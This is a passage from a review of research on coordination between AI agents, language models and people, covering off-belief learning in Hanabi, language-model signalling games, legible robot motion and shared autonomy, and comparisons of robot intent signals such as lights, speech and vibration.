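|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified action decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
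| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Agents at the first level use no conventions, so their scores show how much conventions help. They still averaged nearly 21 points, about 3.2 fewer than other-play agents in self-play. The first-level agents knew both the color and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For another 28%, they knew only the rank, but the cards Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever their color.

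By the fourth level, the loss in self-play performance had almost disappeared, and cross-play scores were two points higher than with other-play. The agents also relied much more on inference, and Fukushima and colleagues found that the gap between the failure rate predicted from literal content and the observed rate grew from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points over five levels. To block conventions altogether, a designer would have to stop at the first level.

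Scores with Color Bot kept rising at higher levels, but scores with Rank Bot peaked at the second level, which suggests that the later levels moved toward color-based play. In three-player Hanabi, the second level was also the best match for Clone Bot.

In practice, separately trained networks don't all reach the single solution that the theory predicts, because they make different errors. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores grew from 0.07 points at the first level to 0.34 at the fourth. In Cat and Dog, separately trained agents began to disagree at the higher levels because first-level agents almost never use the light, which left little data on what it would mean.

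Off-belief learning also assumes that players take turns. If two players must simultaneously choose the same button out of two, neither has a past action to interpret, and the method reduces to self-play. Designers can put the choices in an artificial order, but different orders can produce different policies, so they would have to agree on the order.

### Agreeing on a method but not on the code

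Tests of zero-shot coordination usually pair agents trained by the same program with different random seeds. Separate companies would write their own programs, and small differences between those programs might affect how well their agents coordinate. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this possibility for other-play in Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

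They built 22 versions of the training program, varying details such as the type of memory network, the learning-rate schedule and how the network's weights were initialized. They trained eight agents with each version, then discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even in self-play. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The first average is uncertain by about 0.28 points either way, so the test could have missed a small effect but not a collapse like the one in Hanabi self-play.

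This is reassuring about low-level coding choices, but one team wrote all the versions, so every version relied on the same understanding of other-play, including the same list of symmetries. Independent teams could disagree about both. Wolski and colleagues also note that they tested only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. Off-belief learning has more parts that could differ between implementations, including a separately trained belief network.

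### Which partners people prefer

People have not agreed to any training method, and a good score may not satisfy them. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), people played with a learned other-play agent and a rule-based bot, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found that agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

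*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study by the same group, with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated their teamwork. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people do not object to partners simply because they are learned. The other-play agent again received poor ratings, about the same as the rule-based SmartBot.

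The team's score predicted these ratings only weakly (r = 0.20, leaving out an agent that played at random). An agent's average score with AI partners built by other methods did not significantly predict them. Visible mistakes seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button when a move looked questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed an agent's play concerned a card the agent should have known was unplayable. Other-play agents made this mistake relatively often.

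These correlations are less reliable than the sample of 241 participants suggests, because there were only seven agents apart from the random player. Any trait that two or three off-belief agents happened to share would appear to predict good ratings. The comparisons between particular agents are stronger evidence.

### A benchmark with simulated people

Testing every new agent with people is slow and expensive. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built substitutes for human partners from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on a website whose players use the H-Group's conventions. Networks trained only to imitate the players did badly in positions that people seldom reach, and they lost all their lives in about 71% of three-player games. The researchers therefore continued training with reinforcement learning, but penalized the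 networks for departing from the imitated behavior. In games held out from training, the finished two-player substitutes chose the human player's move 63% of the time.

The substitutes stay on the researchers' server. Competitors register in advance, may train on 3,079 released games, and get one test of 1,000 games. The first two-player results include:

| Agent | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
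| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained to play with an imitator of people | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the H-Group's conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 | 0 |

The off-belief agent scored higher than the other agents without using any human games, and came within two points of the 22.76 that the substitutes averaged when playing with themselves. The other-play agent's median was five points above its average, which suggests that it usually played reasonably well but sometimes lost all its lives and scored zero.

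Describing the conventions to the language model DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled its score, though it played only 100 games per condition and is now an old model. In three-player games it outscored every other agent trained within the challenge's data limit, but there was no off-belief agent to compare it with.

Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested their substitutes against actual people. The substitutes also represent enthusiasts who know a published system, so an agent could do well on this benchmark and still confuse a beginner.

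### Language models that meet for the first time

Language-model agents don't need training on a particular game, and their training data includes a lot of text about how people cooperate. Hayler and colleagues tested whether this helps them in Cat and Dog. The researchers explained the rules, told the models that they would play with other agents, and asked them to maximize the score in those pairings.

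Many models signaled with the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat". In one failed game, it wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, but it chose one to avoid losing 5 points. Its partner, GPT-5.2, wrote that "on means dog" was the natural convention. Some models, including Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned on the light for either animal, which conveyed nothing. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always revealed the animal.

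More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. With GPT-5 mini, the average score fell from 3.23 points at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models became more likely to convince themselves that a shared convention existed. Three larger models revealed the animal more often as effort increased, but by very different amounts:

| How often Ann reveals the animal | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
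|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Newer models were not reliably better either. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time, far more often than its successor GPT-5.6 Sol. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. It had no code, but it behaved as if the copies shared one.

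### A shared written principle

Designers who can agree on a training method could also give their agents the same written instructions. Hayler and colleagues wrote a paragraph that tells agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. It has them check, before acting, whether a different but equivalent signal would work as well and whether two players in identical positions could swap roles.

The test used four models and played every combination of Ann and Ben five times. Without the principle, the pairs averaged 3.3 points. Examples of good coordination from three other games raised this to 4.3, but some pairs still failed. With the principle, every pair earned exactly 5 points in every game. Five games per pair is a small sample, but there were 80 games in all.

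The principle can also prevent partners from forming useful conventions. In a ten-round version of the game, partners can establish a code early and use it for the remaining rounds. Without the principle, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both teams gave up points to reveal the answer every time and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues say off-belief learning would have the same weakness, because a first-level agent treats even a code that has worked for nine rounds as random behavior.

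A similar loss occurred in the earlier matrix game, in the version with two equally good codes and a safe choice worth 8 points. The models wrote their whole strategy as a program. Without the principle, programs from different models averaged 9.53 points because nearly all matched letters to numbers in order, using A for card 1 and C for card 2. With the principle, the average fell to 7.10, below the safe choice. In simplified Hanabi, the principle did not improve scores. A common failure was that the receiver took a hint to mean it should play every card the hint pointed to, when its partner had not meant that.

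### When an obvious choice is enough

The success with letters and numbers is consistent with more favorable results from Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), who tested more than 20 models on focal points in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. Focal points are options that stand out enough for people to choose them without discussion. For example, people asked to name the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger often say 1, 50 or 100.

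The models answered 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with about 50 participants each. The researchers measured the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to favor central options, while people used a wider range of cues. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or exceeded the human level. More reasoning did not help, and sometimes led them to a rule such as picking the first option, even though the options were in random order.

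These tasks are easier than Cat and Dog because both players choose from the same list, neither has private information to convey, and any match counts as success. Players also don't give up a safe alternative by guessing. Two players who match 60% of the time on a question with four options do far better than the 25% expected by chance. In Cat and Dog, agreeing on a light code 60% of the time would earn only 2 points on average, compared with 5 for revealing the animal.

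There is also more than one natural way to pair the labels in Cat and Dog. Some models listed "cat" and "on" first and paired them, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". Agents working in different languages could not rely on alphabetical order to agree on a pairing, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Language models do better when a signal resembles what it stands for. Hayler and colleagues also tested a game in which one player shows a card to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. The best card to show may match the target's features or identify it by elimination. Models that chose their moves one at a time did about as well as people in this game and used the same strategies.

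## Making a robot's movement readable to people

When two possible targets are close together, people can exaggerate a reach to show which one they want. Roboticists have turned the same idea into rules for planning a robot's path.

### Legible and predictable motion

In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished legible robot motion, which lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this distinction to handwriting. People try to write clearly for others but fall back on habit in a diary.

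Calculating either property requires a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect robots to move efficiently. A cost function C gives every path a number, and the most predictable path has the lowest cost. In their main example, C adds up half the squared speed over time, so the most predictable reach is a straight line.

An observer who doesn't know the goal considers how efficient the movement so far would be for each possible goal. If the hand started at S and is now at Q, the probability of goal G is

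P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp[V_G(S) − V_G(Q)] × P(G)

where V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching G from Q, and P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, during the movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

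Here ξ(t) is the hand's position at time t. The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the total duration, so early recognition counts most.

Suppose two cups stand 2 units apart, the hand starts opposite the midpoint between them, and the robot is reaching for the cup on the right. The remaining cost is half the squared distance to a cup. After a quarter of a straight reach, the hand has moved only 0.25 units to the right, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 62%. If the hand instead swings out level with that cup in the same time and then goes straight ahead, the probability at that point is 88%. The score for the whole reach rises from 0.65 to 0.81, although the curved path has a higher cost and is therefore less predictable.

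The curve is a less likely way to reach the right cup than the direct path, but it is an even less likely way to reach the left one. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* that a path can become more legible either by fitting the true goal better or by fitting the other goals worse. Legibility and predictability conflict only when the scene is ambiguous. If the efficient path to one goal would make no sense for any other, the most predictable path is also legible.

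Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between legible and predictable motion with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two kinds of path was statistically significant, but the effect was small. Researchers still use this score, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies it to motion generated by a neural network.

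### How far to exaggerate

In the example with the cups, the calculated probability keeps rising as the hand moves right, even beyond the cup. At 3 units to the right it exceeds 99%, though a real observer would probably wonder what the robot was doing. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that maximizing the legibility score can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable, so they limited the path's cost to β.

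The researchers tested seven limits with a simulated dot and 297 people. Legibility improved as the limit, β, rose to 40, then leveled off. It did not fall significantly even at 320, although they had expected it to fall at higher limits. With the most exaggerated path, however, people tended to answer either very early or only near the end, a problem the researchers' measure did not detect.

In a follow-up, 90 people watched the video up to the halfway point, then said which goal they thought the dot was heading for, how confident they were, and whether it might be heading for neither goal. They were more confident at β = 40 than at β = 320, and more likely to suspect "neither" at 320. A test that lets people choose only from the listed goals can therefore miss exaggeration that looks like a fault. Testers should pause the motion partway and let people answer that the robot is doing something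 else or has malfunctioned.

Some objections may take longer to appear. In *ELEGNT* (2025), a study of expressive movement in a robot without a humanlike body, some participants found the movements too exaggerated and distracting. One participant expected their appeal to fade after the first time, which a single session cannot test. A robot can also make its goal clear and still move unexpectedly. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) cites jitter and abrupt changes of plan as examples.

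### Showing a user what the robot has inferred

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or game controller while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. Intended users include people with motor impairments. The user cannot see what the robot has inferred. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help looks the same for both. The user may keep steering after the robot has inferred the right object, or notice a wrong inference only when the arm goes clearly off course.

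Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, developed a method that makes the arm's movement reveal the inferred goal. Planning a whole path in advance does not suit shared control, because the user can change the arm's course at any moment. Their method instead scores one action *a* at a time:

L(a) = ln π(a | s, θ*) − ln max π(a | s, θ)

Here θ* is the goal that the robot considers most likely, and the maximum is taken over all other goals. The term π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a user who wanted goal θ would take action *a* in situation *s*. The user model assigns higher probability to actions that make progress toward the goal with little effort. L is zero when the action is as likely under θ* as under the alternative most easily confused with it.

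The robot then chooses the action with the highest value of

λL(a) + Q(a)

where Q is the task value, which is minus the distance that would remain to the inferred goal, and λ is the weight on legibility. Consider two candidate moves:

| | Likelihood under the inferred goal | Likelihood under the other goal | Legibility L | Task value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct move | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
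| Curved move | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | −0.25 |

When λ, the weight on legibility, is 0, the robot takes the direct move. The curved move has 0.15 less task value but 1.32 more legibility, so the robot chooses it once λ exceeds 0.15/1.32, or about 0.11. An observer who initially thought the goals equally likely would assign the inferred goal a probability of 52% after the direct move and 80% after the curved one.

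A suitable λ depends on the units, because L is a pure number and Q is a distance. Measuring in millimeters instead of centimeters makes Q ten times larger, so λ must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. Designers therefore cannot copy a weight from another system without accounting for its units.

The method also adjusts how much control the user and the robot each have. While the user is steering, the arm follows a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's. In the simulation study, the user's share started at 60% and could fall to 20% as the robot became more confident and approached the target. When the user let go of the stick, the robot took over.

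### The two shared-autonomy studies

In the simulation study, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two targets close together. Each trial paused halfway so that participants could report whether they thought the robot had understood them and which target they thought it had inferred.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Users who identified the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
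| Intuitiveness (out of 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Collaboration (out of 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people were little better than chance at identifying the inferred target. Legible motion also reduced their control effort, measured as the average size of their input, by 47%. Increasing λ from 5 to 10 made the robot seem more intuitive but not a better collaborator, and some people found it too assertive.

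The other study used a real arm and two boxes 8 centimeters apart. Fifteen people tried it with λ at 0 and at 1. Legible motion reduced effort by 27% and raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25. Reaches took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. If Liu and colleagues averaged effort over time, as they had in the simulation, the longer reaches account for some of the reduction, and total input per reach fell by only about 18%. For safety, they did not stop the arm to ask participants what it had inferred, so the study shows that people steered less but does not directly show that they understood why they could.

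Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should reveal the error sooner, but the robot's extra control could make it harder to correct. Suppose the robot is certain of the wrong target and close to it. Under the simulation's settings, even if the user pushes directly away at full speed, the dot keeps moving toward that target at 60% of full speed until the robot revises its estimate. A test should deliberately make the robot infer the wrong target, then measure how soon people notice and how much effort they need to correct it.

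### Guiding a partner's choice

A robot can also use its movement to suggest what its partner should do. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, had 30 people carry an object to one of four handover points while a wheeled robot came to meet them. The robot predicted each person's path 2.5 seconds ahead. If a different point was closer to the robot, it steered toward a position between that point and the one the person seemed to have chosen. If the person did not respond, the robot could slow down and ask aloud which point they preferred.

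In trials to the two points nearer the robot, people switched from a farther point without a spoken prompt 54% of the time. The robot gave way in 30% of these trials and asked aloud in the other 16%. People rated this robot higher for proposing good solutions than robots that only followed or anticipated them, but its trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average.

These results suggest that movement can influence a partner's choice, but Bo and colleagues did not report how often people switched when the robot was only following or anticipating them. Some people might have switched anyway to meet the robot sooner. The method also treats points closer to the robot as better, though they may not be better for the person.

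A suggestion of this kind can look like an error because the robot deliberately avoids going where the person expects. One participant first thought the robot was heading for the wrong place, then realized it was guiding them. When asked whether the robot was moving toward an incorrect goal, people gave similar answers for all three behaviors. Bo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people recognized the guidance as intentional, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for that. A clearer test would be to ask people partway through what they think the robot wants them to do.

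### When the observer model is wrong

Legible motion depends on what people expect of a particular robot. In Dragan and Srinivasa's first study, people expected the dot and the person to move in a straight line, but they didn't expect this of HERB. The supposedly less predictable path matched their expectations of HERB at least as well as the direct one. When the researchers asked five more people to describe the path they expected, each gave a different answer. One thought HERB's large hand would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. Designers can detect this problem as Dragan and Srinivasa did, by asking people to draw the path they expect before they see the robot move.

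A model can also be wrong about what people need to know. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared five ways of controlling a robot as it moved toward people in a 2-meter-wide hallway. They had 45 people walk back and forth along the hallway while the robot came the other way. The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were on course to pass at least 0.8 meters apart.

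| What the robot's motion signaled | Time before closest approach (s) | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| The side it expected the person not to take | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| The side on which they were already starting to pass | 1.63 | 5.75 |

Signaling the destination was no better than signaling nothing. The robot could only be going to the far end of the hallway, and people needed to know which side it would pass them on.

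This difference did not appear in the questionnaire, where people rated whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going. Their answers did not differ significantly between the five versions. People may have been thinking of the robot's destination, which was always obvious. Another 45 people did the task with three of the versions while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. Their ratings did not distinguish between the versions either, but they and the robot still settled on a safe course earlier when it signaled a passing side.

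However, these times don't measure how well people read the robot's intent, because a swerving robot increases the clearance even if nobody is watching it. The robot did about 23% of the avoiding in the version that settled the course earliest, compared with 9% when it signaled its destination. A study could separate the effects of reading and swerving by comparing when people commit to a side with and without a view of the robot's early movement.

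### Many possible goals

Moving away from one object often means moving toward another. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to the middle object in a row is the direct one, because exaggerating the movement in either direction would suggest a neighboring object. Liu and colleagues' action score has a similar limit, since L is positive only if the action is less likely under every alternative.

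Tests with a few well-spaced objects can hide this problem. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (*Through the Clutter*, 2024) had 40 people watch robot arms reach for objects on a table. They compared an established method with one that moves the hand as if the other objects repelled it. With five objects in a row, the two methods performed about equally well, and people seemed fairly sure of the target. When 20 objects cluttered the table, guesses were farther off, and the repelling method produced significantly more legible movements.

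After each section of the reach, Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues asked people to rank their five best guesses of the target, then measured how far the guessed objects were from the true one. This distinguishes a person who is deciding between two neighboring objects from one who has no idea, which counting correct answers does not.

Learned methods also need to take the layout into account. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes an earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, for not accounting for how ambiguous a scene is and for relying on designers to set the strength of exaggeration by hand.

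### Movement that the observer cannot see

The original score assumes that the observer sees the robot's exact position throughout. But an observer watching from the side may barely see a swing to the right. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) therefore calculates the cost of a path as it appears in the observer's flat view of the scene. When one bottle is behind another, the farther bottle appears higher in that view, so the resulting path rises instead of swinging sideways.

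With a simulated arm, people identified the goal 44% of the time when the robot planned for their viewpoint, and 20% when it planned for an observer who sees everything. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's other examples, both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, and the motion planned for the all-seeing observer misled people.

This failure may appear only partway through a movement. In a test with a dot seen from the side, people became less confident about the correct goal near the end, when the dot came down toward its target. Several said it seemed to be changing goals. Testers therefore need to check the movement at several moments from where people will stand, not only from above, the view designers often use.

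An object can also hide part of the path. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' model, exaggeration has no benefit while the robot is out of sight, so the robot moves almost straight while hidden and exaggerates more where people can see it. In a study with 94 people, the obstruction had a small window, and a path that passed the window was more legible than an equally efficient path that missed it. Yammanuru and colleagues extend this to several observers by scoring only the part of the path that each observer can see.

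From some viewpoints, changing the arm's path may not be enough to make the robot's goal clear. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot could also move its head and torso.

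## Comparing movement with lights, text and speech

When a robot's path doesn't make its intent clear, the robot can also look at its target, light up, display text or speak. Studies that compare these options usually call movement and gaze implicit and the other signals explicit, but they don't all classify signals the same way. Some "implicit" cues, such as a shrug or a bow, affect the task only by communicating, which makes them closer to explicit messages.

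### Early studies of gaze and reaching

In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (2005), Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues had 21 people teach a humanoid robot called Leonardo the names of three colored buttons, then get it to switch them all on. People spoke and pointed, but Leonardo could not speak, and it sometimes misheard a phrase or missed a gesture. With some participants, it looked at whatever they pointed to and shrugged when it did not understand. With the others, it stared straight ahead until it was about to press or point to a button, and it nodded or shook its head only in answer to questions.

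The researchers analyzed videos of nine people in each group. Those who saw the extra cues finished in 101 seconds on average, compared with 175 for the others, and had three errors, compared with six. If Leonardo didn't look at the blue button, people who saw the cues could point again immediately. The others discovered the problem only when they asked Leonardo to use the button.

Breazeal and colleagues did not report a significance test for the times. People who saw the cues also felt they understood the robot better, but that difference is significant only on a one-sided test. The groups differed in shrugs, blinks and posture as well as gaze, so the experiment is better evidence for prompt feedback in general than for any one kind of movement. Feedback can also mislead people. In one session, Leonardo nodded by accident, and the person took longer than usual to discover that it had not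 learned the button's name.

Such cues may matter most when a task is hard. *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations* (Admoni, Weng and colleagues, 2016) found that a robot's nonverbal behavior made little difference to an easy task, but improved recall and shortened completion times when people had more steps to memorize or were interrupted.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible reaching helps people work with a robot, not just guess its goal. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a robot that fetched one of four colored cups. Each person had to work out which cup it was reaching for and gather the ingredients of that color. The robot used legible motion, predictable motion or "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

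When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but they did not finish the order significantly sooner (p = 0.27), partly because some of them hesitated and looked back at the robot to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well. Functional motion was much worse than either, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible of several functional paths, so this result reflects a bad case rather than a typical one.

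Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, too. Another 16 people only watched videos, and in about 70% of their choices they picked the direct motion as closer to what they had expected. People who find a movement helpful may therefore come to believe they expected it, which makes ratings after a shared task a poor test of predictability.

### A planner that decides when to signal

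When a robot and a person approach the same point at right angles, they have to settle who goes first. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) describes a planner that can communicate through the robot's movement, a vibrating device worn by the person, or both. One long vibration means the robot will go first, and three short pulses mean it will yield.

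The planner looks three seconds ahead and repeats these steps every half second:

1. It estimates how likely the person thinks it is that the robot will yield, given the robot's recent movement and the last vibration.
2. It predicts the path she would take if she expected the robot to yield and the path she would take if she did not. It weights the two by her estimated belief.
3. It finds the robot's best movement with no vibration, with one long vibration and with three short pulses. Each plan's score reflects the progress and effort of both parties and the risk of collision, minus a fixed penalty for vibrating.
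4. The robot carries out the first half second of the best plan.

The model assumes that a vibration becomes less informative with time. If both intentions seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person gives to the signaled one after *t* seconds is

P = (A e^(−t/M) + 1) / (A e^(−t/M) + 2)

where A sets the strength of the signal and M how long it lasts. With A = 8, the probability starts at 90%, falls to 80% after M seconds and reaches 58% after 3M.

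Suppose a plan in which the robot yields is worth 10 points if Ann expects it to yield and 4 if she does not. If the robot's movement leaves her undecided, the plan is worth 7 points on average, and a vibration with A = 8 raises this to 9.4. If she is already 95% sure, the plan is worth 9.7 and a vibration adds less than 0.3. If vibrating carries a penalty of one point, the robot should do it only when she is undecided. In simulation, the planner likewise signaled only when it was unclear who would reach the crossing first.

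Che and colleagues then tested it with 12 people, who crossed a room while remembering numbers for arithmetic questions. Each person experienced three versions of the robot: one that only avoided collisions, one that planned its movement with the model, and one that could also vibrate the device. They did ten practice trials with each version, after which they learned what the robot had intended, and ten test trials.

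| | Collision avoidance | Planned movement | Planned movement and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passed in front when the robot meant to yield | 33% | 72% | 94% |
| Person passed in front when the robot meant to go first | 55% | 50% | 11% |
| Person's path when the robot meant to yield (m) | 6.79 | 6.62 | 6.42 |
| Person's path when the robot meant to go first (m) | 6.91 | 6.68 | 6.64 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 3.33 | 4.58 | 6.58 |

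Planned movement helped people recognize that the robot was yielding, because the robot slowed down earlier. It did little to show that the robot meant to go first, probably because a robot that keeps its speed might still slow down later. Adding vibration removed most of this confusion. It did not shorten paths significantly compared with planned movement alone, though the planned versions generally did better than the collision-avoidance version. Trust rose significantly with planned movement and again with vibration, but Che and colleagues measured it with a single question.

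The comparison probably understates what movement can do, because the planner did not optimize legibility. The robot also reacted to how people walked, so if someone cautious hung back, it sometimes had no need to slow down and that person never saw it yield. Bolder people learned sooner that it would yield. But everyone had learned beforehand what the vibrations meant. No version used vibration without planned movement, so the experiment does not show how much the movement still contributed once people could feel the signal.

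### Five versions of a robot dog's next move

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of signal on one robot, the four-legged Spot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten clips, about ten seconds long, of the robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move. They predicted its next action by choosing from six answers, including "other", and rated their confidence and trust.

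| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body motion | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | – |
| Speech | 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | 88% | above 5.5 |

Body motion roughly tripled accuracy but slightly lowered confidence. The lower confidence may be an improvement, because people who saw no signal were moderately confident and nearly always wrong. But someone who reads a robot correctly and doubts their reading may still wait, as some of the tea makers did. Differences in trust between the signals were not statistically significant.

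Adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not make predictions more accurate than speech or text alone, but it raised confidence slightly, to about 6.1 for two explicit signals. The test used videos, in which every signal reaches the viewer. On a street, noise can drown out speech and a parked van can hide a screen, and a second signal is then more useful than this test could show.

Cohen and colleagues also tested conflicting signals, such as displaying "turning right" while the robot's body turned left. People were less confident than when the signals agreed, especially when body motion contradicted an explicit signal, but no less confident than when there was no signal at all. Their trust fell only slightly. These mild reactions may not carry over to a sidewalk, where believing the wrong signal could put someone in the robot's way.

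The high scores for text and speech are unsurprising, since the phrase "turning left" practically repeats one of the possible answers. The researchers also enlarged the display to make it easy to see. The body motions included leaning, bowing, crouching and pointing with an arm, and were not optimized for legibility. The robot's underlying path was the same in every version of a scenario, so the 44% score applies only to this set of gestures, many of them unnecessary for walking. It does not show what a carefully planned path could convey.

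The study also measured only prediction. Participants did not have to step aside, cross or finish a job with the robot. Dragan and colleagues' experiment shows that quicker recognition does not always make a team significantly quicker.

### The same signals on a screen and in a museum

Lights in particular may look clearer on video than in person. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same signals with 97 people online and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich. A wheeled robot communicated either with colored lights or through a small humanoid mounted on top, which spoke, gestured and turned its head. The robot stopped before announcing a turn, so people could not infer the direction from its path.

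On average, people interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online but only 35% in the museum, and accuracy fell most for lights. The museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, from various angles, and could not replay the signals, so the robot's physical presence was only one of several differences between the two settings. Still, most robots will have to communicate under conditions more like the museum's.

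Across both settings, 77% of people understood the humanoid's turn announcement, while 33% understood a yellow light sweeping along the base. For a request for attention, the figures were 85% and 39%. The gap was smaller for an error, which 91% recognized from the humanoid and 77% from a pulsing red light. Many people already associate red with a fault. The sweeping light was based on a convention from cars, which people did not readily apply to this robot.

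The ranking reversed when an obstacle blocked the robot. With the red light, 77% of people answered that an error had occurred, compared with 54% for the humanoid with speech and 28% for the humanoid without speech. But the humanoid was asking people to clear the way, and the list of answers did not include that. People who answered that the robot wanted attention had arguably understood it better than those who reported an error.

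### Automated vehicles at crosswalks

Pedestrians have a lot of practice at reading how cars move. According to *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026), they decide whether to cross mostly from a vehicle's speed, distance and rolling motion. In earlier research, external human–machine interfaces, which are lights and displays on the outside of automated vehicles, shortened crossings by about a second. The paper suggests this may be too little to justify their cost.

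In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023) tested movement and light together at a real crosswalk with a self-driving car. The car approached at 30 km/h and began braking either 40 or 20 meters from its stopping point, which gave pedestrians about 9.6 or 4.8 seconds to see it slow down. In some trials, a light strip on the bumper glowed red while the car was cruising and turned green when it started to brake. The car always stopped in these trials, but participants did not know it would.

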